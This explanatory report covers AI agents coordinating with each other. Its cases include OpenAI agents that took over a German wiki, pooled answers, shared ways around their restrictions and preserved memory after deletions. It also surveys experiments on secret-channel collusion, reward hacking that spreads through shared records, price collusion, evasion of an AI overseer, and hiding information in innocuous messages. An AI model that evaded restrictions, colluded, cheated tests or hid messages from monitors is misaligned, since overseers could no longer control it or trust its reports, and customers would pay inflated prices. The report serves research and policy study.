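In September 2026 it emerged that other OpenAI agents had done something similar on the open internet that spring. DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). tbreak (2026) reports that agents first managed to write to it on 24 May and that their activity rose sharply in June.

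Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the messages, many of them from deleted pages. They counted 18,000 posts under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The number of agents is unknown because one agent may have used several names. Other outlets report 15,000 or 17,000 posts, apparently because they counted only part of the activity.

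The agents mostly traded answers. Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the agents had to look up information online and could read the internet but not write to it. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results, and shared ways around their restrictions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the task as a timed test. A time limit makes shared answers particularly valuable. If 50 agents have the same question and it takes 20 minutes to research, one agent's post can save the others more than 16 hours in total.

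The researchers said the agents were doing a search task, while Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking skills. The researchers' account seems more likely, since at least one page the agents created was about construction wages.

After the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages and told each other where to find them, Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents were trying to preserve their shared memory.

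The researchers had to infer who ran the agents. About half the names referred to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and people connected with OpenAI visited the site. The agents' activity dropped soon after those visits, which suggests OpenAI had noticed and stopped them. OpenAI confirmed its role the day after the report came out. It called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning the AI systems had not followed their developers' intentions. It also promised a framework for disclosing such cases. It did not say when it had found out, but Seetharaman and Satter's sources said officials had known for weeks.

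Volunteers soon found likely traces of agents on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts. Axios noted that outsiders had not confirmed many of them and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. A second article by Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a single question on cancer statistics in Iowa. The researchers think these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

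### Three kinds of memory

The repository and the wiki both became memory stores open to many agents. Anyone who found them could read what strangers had left and add to it, and nobody checked the entries as a good credit bureau would. Agents can also learn from narrower records. An agent's own history contains what it has seen and done, including its private notes. A record shared by two agents, such as their messages to each other, is available only to them.

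Three sets of experiments tested different kinds of record. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, gave pairs of agents a private channel or a private hint. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, also studied pairs and separated the agents' messages to each other from each agent's own notes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, mainly tested a record open to a whole team, then checked whether its effect stayed in an agent's own history.

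### Choosing a secret channel

Zeng and Rudzicz offered their agents a way to talk, which nobody had offered the agents at OpenAI, and watched which ones accepted. The agents played two four-player games. In one, players lay cards face down, often lie about them, and may challenge the previous player's claim. In the other, they harvest apples and have to clean a shared river to keep the apples growing.

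Each agent could accept or refuse a secret tool shared with one partner, after being told explicitly that the tool was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer was worded neutrally and left out the unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58 per cent of the time. A warning about ethics cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16 per cent.

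An agent that accepted a tool formed an alliance only if its partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret hint but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. One unwilling partner can therefore prevent a lot of collusion between two agents, but it has much less effect on an open message board, where an agent can find someone else.

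Agents that did pair up used the channel much as a cartel would. In the card game, allies told each other their cards and promised not to challenge one another. They challenged 31 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small, older models for this part, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would collude. The effect of the tool's description is more worrying, because someone who wanted agents to collude probably wouldn't describe the tool as unfair.

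### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid's experiments more closely resemble the situation on the OpenAI message board. He ran 17 of them with 20,111 agents and published his plans in advance. Each agent had to write a program that would pass several tests, including a faulty one that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem.

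Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Agents that saw only honest work cheated 4 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for those that saw an accepted cheat.

In the first round, when the file was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33 per cent of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that did not get the sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

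An agent might copy a teammate's cheat because it seems permitted or simply because it shows how to pass. Vaid separated the two by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents still copied code that they knew an auditor had rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Agents can therefore still learn how to cheat from a record that keeps rejected work visible.

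Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In each network, he planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent.

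Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. A warning in the team chat helped, but one in the shared file, above the honest agent's own code, made almost no difference.

The habit of cheating stayed mostly with the agent that had picked it up, evidently because an agent's full history can preserve a habit that a summary mostly omits. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, with an empty team file, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, only slightly above that baseline. In the large networks, where the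 system never labelled any work as accepted, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Results varied considerably by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while seeing a single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 per cent. Many of the detailed results come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks had the same kind of faulty test. The experiments are strong evidence that a shared record can spread cheating, but the exact rates probably won't carry over to other work.

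### Ending collusion once it has formed

Cahyono took pairs of agents that were already colluding and tested what would make them stop. Each agent in a pair checked a piece of code and then had to accept or reject its partner's check. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the partner's complete log, but logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and messages could hold only 200. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject everything. But it earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the partner's work, and since the work was usually sound, accepting earned more points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted.

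He saved 15 colluding pairs for each of three models and restarted every pair under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty for breaking the rule, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
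| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. Afterwards, the agents' memories could sustain it. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent, the newcomer rejected everything, but its partner still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs when one experienced agent remained, and in 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It often returned even when the newcomer was a different model.

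The effect of deleting only part of the memory depended on the model. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when Cahyono removed the pair's past messages, but it still colluded in 66 per cent of rounds when it lost only its private notes. DeepSeek kept colluding almost unchanged whichever part it lost.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule workable, so that an agent could follow it and still earn the reward. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs would fit, and then made one agent's work faulty. Despite its history of accepting everything, the other agent accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models.

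This is an unusually mild form of collusion, because accepting a good summary is a sensible response to a rule nobody can follow. Cahyono considers only its persistence a problem. Agents that gain by breaking a workable rule might be harder to correct. The agents could also see their entire history, while many real agents work from summaries. In Vaid's experiment, cheating carried over much less when agents worked from summaries.

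The last row of the table matches what happened at OpenAI. By 26 June, agents were leaving each other messages in the package repository. After an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests the next day, with many tasks still impossible and the repository still open to every agent. By the afternoon of 8 July, new agents were posting messages again.

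## AI agents that set prices and trade

OpenAI's agents could write to one another, which most pricing agents can't do. But sellers can collude tacitly just by watching each other's prices, and several groups of researchers have tested whether language models do so. In most of these experiments, the models set prices above the competitive level, though how far above depended heavily on the model, its instructions and the information it was given.

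### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments use a simulated market from a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues of Q-learning, an older type of program that learns prices by trial and error. Two sellers each offer one product that costs $1 to make. The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival keeps some customers. In every round, both sellers set their prices at the same time. Each then sees both prices, its own sales and its own profit, and takes that history into the next round. The sellers can't send messages and don't know how demand depends on price.

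Researchers compare the results with two benchmark prices. At the competitive price of $1.47, neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price of $1.92 is what a single owner of both products would charge. Each seller earns about 22 units of profit per round at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. If one seller cuts its price to $1.65 while the other stays at $1.92, the seller that cut its price earns 41 and the other earns about 20.

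A price cut therefore earns a seller an extra 7 for one round, but costs it 12 in every later round if its rival responds by competing. As in the two-seller example at the start of this account, collusion can last if both sellers' discount factors are at least 7/(7 + 12), or about 0.4.

### How much the instructions matter

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing sellers in runs of 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating or punishing price cuts. After each round, the agents wrote down plans and insights that they could read in the next one.

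Researchers tried two versions of the pricing agent's instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. With the second version, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, well above the competitive level. With the first version, prices were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

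When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version of the prompt whether undercutting usually increases sales, the agents said yes in all 20 trials. The remark about lower prices therefore changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should weaken collusion, according to economic theory, but those agents still charged an average of $1.69. They also wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction made them think about the future. A shopkeeper would have trouble predicting how a harmless-looking prompt will affect prices.

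A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they do. They returned the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore help keep prices up, though the effect of one sentence is small.

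The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the first version of the instructions, an agent whose rival had cut its price by 10 cents lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and by about 2 cents in total counting later rounds. In the example above, a response of that size would reduce the profit of the seller who cut to $1.65 for one round by about 3, less than half of what it gained from the cut. The agents may respond more strongly to a large cut than these averages suggest, but they may also be keeping prices high to avoid a price war that would not happen.

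In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer and more capable model than GPT-4, using the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged $1.79, and profits were about halfway between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 still did not price competitively, but it colluded less successfully than GPT-4.

### Agents with different goals and data

These experiments mostly gave both sellers the same model and the same information. Keppo and colleagues wanted to know whether collusion survives when sellers differ, as they usually do in real markets. They used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran each version of the market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A patient agent had a discount factor of 0.95, while an impatient one cared only about profit in the current round. The results with two sellers were these:

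| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one larger and one smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

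The result on unequal data bears most directly on shared price feeds. If a seller notices its rival's price cut only with probability q, the discount factor the rival needs rises from 7/(7 + 12) to 7/(7 + 12q). When q is one in four, the factor is 0.7 instead of about 0.4. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on $1.60 and did not respond to the other's attempts to raise the price. The better-informed agent then undercut it at $1.55.

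This supports the idea that cutting off a competitor's data can weaken collusion, but Keppo and colleagues did not test a market in which neither agent saw the other's prices, and their experiment covers only one set of products and costs. An agent that holds its price steady can make its rival price either more or less aggressively. In the Australian petrol market, by contrast, margins rose after one retailer gave up its live data.

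Using models of different sizes barely changed the price, but the agents took more than twice as long to settle on one. The larger model chose a price early, and the smaller one gradually followed.

Keppo and colleagues also added more sellers, all of them patient. They reported that prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and only 3 per cent with five. However, they measured all of these against $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market, so the later figures are too low:

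| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47, as reported | Competitive price for that many sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

With three sellers, $2.00 is also the monopoly price, so those agents colluded about as well as possible. Five agents never settled on a common price. The $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so most of them were charging more. Adding a fourth and fifth seller clearly made collusion harder, but five agents were still far from fully competitive.

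Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller tests five times each with GPT-5-mini, and differences between the agents again lowered prices. Prices were 57 per cent above the competitive level for two patient agents with equal data, and still 42 per cent above it with unequal data. At 57 per cent, the price is $2.31, far above the monopoly price. Customers lose a great deal, but each seller earns only about 24, hardly more than by competing, so price is a poor measure of how well agents collude.

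Two patient GPT-5-mini agents instructed to avoid collusion charged $1.04, barely above cost, and would have earned about 2 per round instead of the 22 they could have made by competing normally. Few firms would use such a prompt, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether a firm had done so.

### Mixing models from different companies

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested a kind of difference that Keppo and colleagues had left out, with sellers using models from different companies. There were four sellers in each market. They used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Lee ran every combination below 20 times for 200 rounds. The last column shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured, so zero means that they earned no more than competing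 sellers would:

| Four sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | $2.06 | 35% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | $1.55 | −4% |
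| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | $1.55 | −11% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The competitive price in this market is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The GPT sellers earned less than sellers charging the competitive price would, because their prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

On average, the mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the extra profit and the single-model markets 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in a market mattered more than whether they were all the same. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude always at $2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. But after adjusting for the number of comparisons, only the effect in the market with one of each is statistically convincing on its own.

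The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues recommend a diversity of algorithms, but their evidence for it comes from pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. They gave sellers different goals and data, which in theory should weaken collusion, whereas Lee kept both the same and changed only the model. Keppo's closest test to Lee's, which used two sizes of DeepSeek model, also found almost no effect. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found much the same in two-seller markets, where pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matching pairs.

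The two studies differ more on how the number of sellers affects collusion. Four DeepSeek agents colluded rather weakly in both studies, but Lee's four Claude agents usually settled on a price near the monopoly level within 15 rounds. Whether four sellers are enough to protect customers seems to depend on which model the sellers use.

Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than its single-model counterparts, and it is perhaps the most realistic. Its low prices may have more to do with GPT's erratic pricing than with the mix of four models, because markets that included GPT rarely settled on a stable price, whatever the other models were. Lee did not test a market with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek but no GPT, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

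In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price up, charging $1.85 on average, while DeepSeek charged $1.79 and earned noticeably higher profits as a result. In Stigler's theory such undercutting should destroy the collusion, but here it didn't, because once the market had settled, Gemini sellers newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. A regulator looking for the seller that gained most would therefore find one that followed the price rather than led it.

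### What the market shows its sellers

The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller, which normally pushes prices down close to cost. Agents that saw the full list of past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round could still keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead saw a summary of their own past profits and chose a set of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 rounds.

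These two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show whether the rival's prices, the frequency of decisions or the form of the answer caused the different results. It does show that examining the model and its prompt is not enough to predict the prices it will set.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five AI sellers and five AI buyers trade metal in lots for 30 rounds. In some conditions, agents could communicate. The double auction worked much like an order book, with each trade priced halfway between the bid and the ask. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer.

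The market showed every seller all current bids and asks, those of the last five rounds, and past trades. Each seller also had its own memory store, to which it added one entry per round, and a page of strategy notes. No other seller could read these. In most conditions, a seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The results varied with the conditions:

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
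|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 sellers with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages with pressure to make more profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Both the overseer and the pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Without messages, the sellers coordinated less and asked for lower prices. The overseer, another AI agent, read all the messages and scored them for signs of collusion. If it gave the highest score, the market limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as an arrow pointing down, but overall the sellers coordinated less.

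The pressure came from a message, purportedly from the chief executive, threatening to decommission agents that did not maintain their profit margins. Sellers that received it asked for high prices from the start, whether or not the overseer was watching. The threat of being decommissioned evidently influenced them more than the threat of losing their licence.

In a separate comparison, the average trade price was $88.63 when all the sellers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $91.44 when they all ran on GPT-4.1, and $89.37 when the market included both models. The uncertainty ranges overlap, as they do for the first two rows of the table, so neither difference in trade prices is conclusive.

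The sellers' collusion was also not very profitable. Sellers who could message each other asked for more than many buyers would pay. The prices and profits imply that they made roughly 43 of 150 possible trades, compared with 79 for sellers who couldn't. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand. An average of $90.52 is therefore poor evidence of collusion by itself. The sellers' messages and the fall in trade are better evidence that they were trying to collude.

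Most pricing experiments simulate buyers with a formula. In this one, buyers could refuse a price and wait, which may be why the sellers' high asking prices so often failed.

### One model advising both sellers

In all these experiments, the sellers' agents made separate decisions, even when they ran on the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how prices could rise if two sellers ask the same language model for advice and its provider retrains it on both sellers' results.

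Each of the two sellers charges either a high or a low price. In one version of the model, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

The language model has a hidden tendency to favour high prices. If this tendency is 50 per cent, the model favours the high price in half of all rounds and the low price in the rest. The favoured price is the same for both sellers in any given round, but the model's answers are partly random. Output fidelity is the chance that a recommendation matches the favoured price. After each batch of rounds, the provider compares the profits that followed high and low recommendations, and retrains the model to favour whichever was more profitable.

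Suppose the tendency is 50 per cent and output fidelity is 90 per cent. When one seller gets a high recommendation, the other gets one too 82 per cent of the time. The average profit after each recommendation is then:

high: 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73

low: 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 2.27

High prices look better, so retraining strengthens the tendency to recommend them. If fidelity is only 70 per cent, the sellers get the same advice 58 per cent of the time. The average payoff is then 2.37 for high prices and 2.63 for low prices, so retraining favours low prices.

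The comparison is misleading because it doesn't separate the effect of a seller's own price from the effect of its rival's. High recommendations coincide with high profits mainly because the rival has probably received the same advice. If a provider calculated what a seller would have earned from a low price while its rival's price stayed the same, it would always find that the low price earned more.

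High prices can last only if fidelity is above a threshold. If each seller earns 2r when both charge the high price, with r between 1 and 2, the threshold is

(1 + √((2 − r)/r))/2.

In the example r is 1.5, so the fidelity threshold is about 79 per cent. The model always ends up favouring low prices below that threshold, while above it the outcome depends on the model's initial tendency to favour high prices. With 90 per cent fidelity, a model whose initial tendency is more than about 8 per cent ends up at about 92 per cent, and the sellers then charge the high price in roughly 84 per cent of cases. If the initial tendency is lower than that, it falls to zero. With perfect fidelity, any initial tendency above zero eventually leads the sellers to always charge the high price.

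Cao and Hu point out that firms usually want high fidelity because they don't want a pricing tool that gives a different answer each time. Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, also makes high prices more likely if the model is already biased strongly enough towards them, because random results are less likely to undo that bias.

A seller that sometimes ignores the advice lowers fidelity. If both sellers picked at random 30 per cent of the time, fidelity of 90 per cent would effectively fall to 78 per cent, just below the threshold. The model also assumes that the provider sees the sellers' profits and trains on them. Cao and Hu note that several providers collect users' conversations by default, but this doesn't show that any provider retrains its models to recommend the most profitable prices. A provider that did would be a hub like RealPage, even if nobody there had intended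 to affect prices.

### When agents are merely alike

Agents that run on the same model can behave alike without responding to one another at all. Suppose ten of them trade in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If the agents' errors were independent, averaging ten forecasts would cancel out much of the error. But if they learned from the same data, they will often be wrong in the same direction. When the errors of any two agents have correlation c, n agents are worth only

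n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.70, ten agents are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. Even a thousand would be worth only slightly more than 1.4.

When many trading agents share a bias, the market price can be badly wrong while many traders appear to agree on it. That is a problem for anyone who relies on the price, but it isn't collusion, because the agents don't adjust to one another and may all lose money. Shopping agents share a similar bias toward taking the first offer, which costs their own customers money.

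Researchers can distinguish collusion from mere similarity by changing one agent's price and seeing whether the others react. Colluding agents should respond to a price cut, while agents that are merely alike should keep pricing as before. Fish and colleagues' method of returning a simulation to an earlier round makes this test easy in a laboratory. In a real market, researchers would have to wait for something that directly changes only one seller's price, such as a rise in that seller's costs.

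Similarity can still help agents collude. Sellers normally struggle to find terms they all accept, but the four Gemini agents in each of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets started at exactly $3.00 without communicating. In 16 of these markets, they then came down to a price that earned them good profits. In the other 4, they stayed at $3.00 and each earned less than half of what it would have made by competing, so the shared price helped neither the sellers nor their customers.

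### From the laboratory to real markets

Laboratory markets leave out many of the things that normally hold prices down. No new seller can enter when profits are high, customers usually can't bargain or search, and no manager steps in when sales collapse. Costs and demand mostly stay the same, so a rival's price cut is easy to recognise. Most of the agents sell a single product, while a real shop may sell thousands.

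Some omissions may have made collusion harder. The pricing agents could not email one another, share a supplier or read a common memory store. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

The length of a round is also unclear. If agents set prices once a day, Lee's 200 rounds cover more than six months, and a firm would probably notice and correct a price that was losing it money. If they set prices every minute, 200 rounds take a little over three hours.

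Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues thought these uses were too recent to have produced much public data.

There is more evidence on other pricing software. Cao and Hu report that Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent after both had adopted algorithmic pricing, but did not rise when only one had. This fits collusion better than the idea that the software simply helps a station set better prices, because then a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that firms using AI to set prices increased their markups faster than other firms did. This is weaker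 evidence of collusion, because a firm may also raise its markup by learning more about its own customers.

To test language models in the same way, researchers would need to know which sellers use which model and when they started, as Calder-Wang and Kim knew for landlords' pricing software. The sellers' prompts also matter, since changing a few words in the prompt was enough to change the price in Fish and colleagues' experiment, but prompts are harder to find out about.

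## What the industry cases predict about AI agents

There is still little data on AI agents in real markets, so forecasts about them rest mostly on laboratory experiments and on what people did with earlier shared systems. The argument from those earlier systems goes roughly like this:

1. Shared systems make it cheaper for their users to agree on terms, detect deviations and punish them.
2. AI agents use shared systems.
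3. Agents sometimes gain from coordinating.
4. Agents meet repeatedly, or inherit records from agents that did.
5. So harmful coordination among agents should appear where these conditions hold.

All four premises are plausible, but they need qualifying, and the conclusion doesn't follow automatically even if they are true.

### Do agents act on what they detect?

The industry cases show that a shared system can make collusion easier, but not that it usually raises prices. Nasdaq's dealers had their quoting convention before they shared a screen. Air fares recovered under rules that banned the easiest ways to signal, and Germany's fuel database probably helped drivers more than stations.

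AI agents raise a further doubt, because a price feed helps a seller punish price cuts only if the seller responds to the prices it sees. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether agents do. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. A seller that maximizes only its current profit would have a response of about 0.3 to 0.4, so only a larger response suggests punishment.

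Of nine pricing agents that relied on a prompt without further training, only one, running on GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched them almost exactly, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a working cartel. Other agents seem to have priced high because of fixed rules. Multiplying every amount of money in the market by ten brought the prices of one small model, Qwen3-8B, down from far above the monopoly level to about that level. This change of scale should make no difference to sellers that are colluding.

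Tran and Yu also trained an even smaller model against different rivals. The model learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts when its rival copied its last price. When the rival kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts, though this reliably made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs. Pairs of models trained either way could earn nearly the full cartel profit, so their profits alone couldn't show which models would punish a price cut.

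If most agents ignore their rivals, a faster price feed won't help them collude, and a newcomer can undercut them without starting a price war. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produces them. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause, since hiding rivals' prices from agents that ignore them would have no effect.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's pricing agents behave like the airlines, but it may be weaker in a few years. A firm whose agent keeps losing customers to a cheaper rival will want to replace or retrain it, and the small model learned to match price cuts by training against such a rival.

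### Shared systems, motives and memory

Agents already share package repositories, tool registries and models, but there is much less evidence of competitors' agents sharing a system built for trading. Chan and colleagues expect common systems to spread more slowly between organisations than within them, because different companies may choose incompatible protocols. But competing agents can also share systems that already exist. An agent that sets petrol prices can read the same fuel database as a human manager, and a hotel's agent can take advice from the same pricing supplier as the hotel next door.

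It is less obvious that agents gain from coordinating, because an agent has no profits of its own. It has a motive only if its instructions or training reward the results of coordination. An agent told to maximise long-run profit may have that motive, but one told to sell all its stock by Friday has little reason to keep prices up. Firms can't rely on instructions to remove the motive. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), GPT-5-mini agents told to avoid collusion charged barely more than cost, but DeepSeek-R1 agents still tended to collude when told not to.

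Many agents also run for only a few minutes, so a threat of lower profits next week should not deter them. If a seller has a discount factor of d and a chance s of still existing in the next period, its effective discount factor is ds. With d = 0.99 and s = 0.4, this is about 0.40, which is below the 0.50 that two sellers need to collude even when rivals respond after one period. But the shop outlives its agent, and if it gives each new agent the old one's records and the same long-run goal, s is close to 1 again. How much of the old agent's behavior carries over depends on the records. In Vaid's experiments, a summary passed on little of the habit of cheating.

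Even when these conditions hold, sellers still have to find terms that suit them all. Perth's petrol stations had public data for years before they settled on a pricing pattern. The argument is therefore more useful for predicting where harmful coordination could arise than how often or how soon it will.

### How agents differ from firms

Competing firms may use copies of one model, which strengthens the prediction a little because copies may choose the same opening price without communicating, as Lee's Gemini sellers did. But Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, note that shared training data can produce false signs of coordination, so parallel prices are weaker evidence of coordination among agents than among people.

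Agents lack a lasting identity, which makes deals between them harder because an agent can't easily punish a partner that has vanished or changed its name. This matters little for pricing agents, since the shop keeps its name whichever agent it uses. It causes more trouble for whoever polices the agents because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer whose "Model A" has a bad record could release a slightly altered "Model A.1" with a clean one. Chan and colleagues suggest tying agents to a person or company, much as a number plate ties a car to its owner.

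Agents can write in almost any text field, which makes the prediction considerably stronger. The airline decree could cover footnotes and fare codes because a fare had only a few fields. The OpenAI agents put messages in directory names and "property" fields, and requested web pages with invented names that the repository then stored. Wijk and colleagues report that posting on the main board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The main board's founder didn't know that another group of agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier.

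Banning suspicious words would not be enough to stop agents from coordinating. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, mentions an experiment in which agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather.

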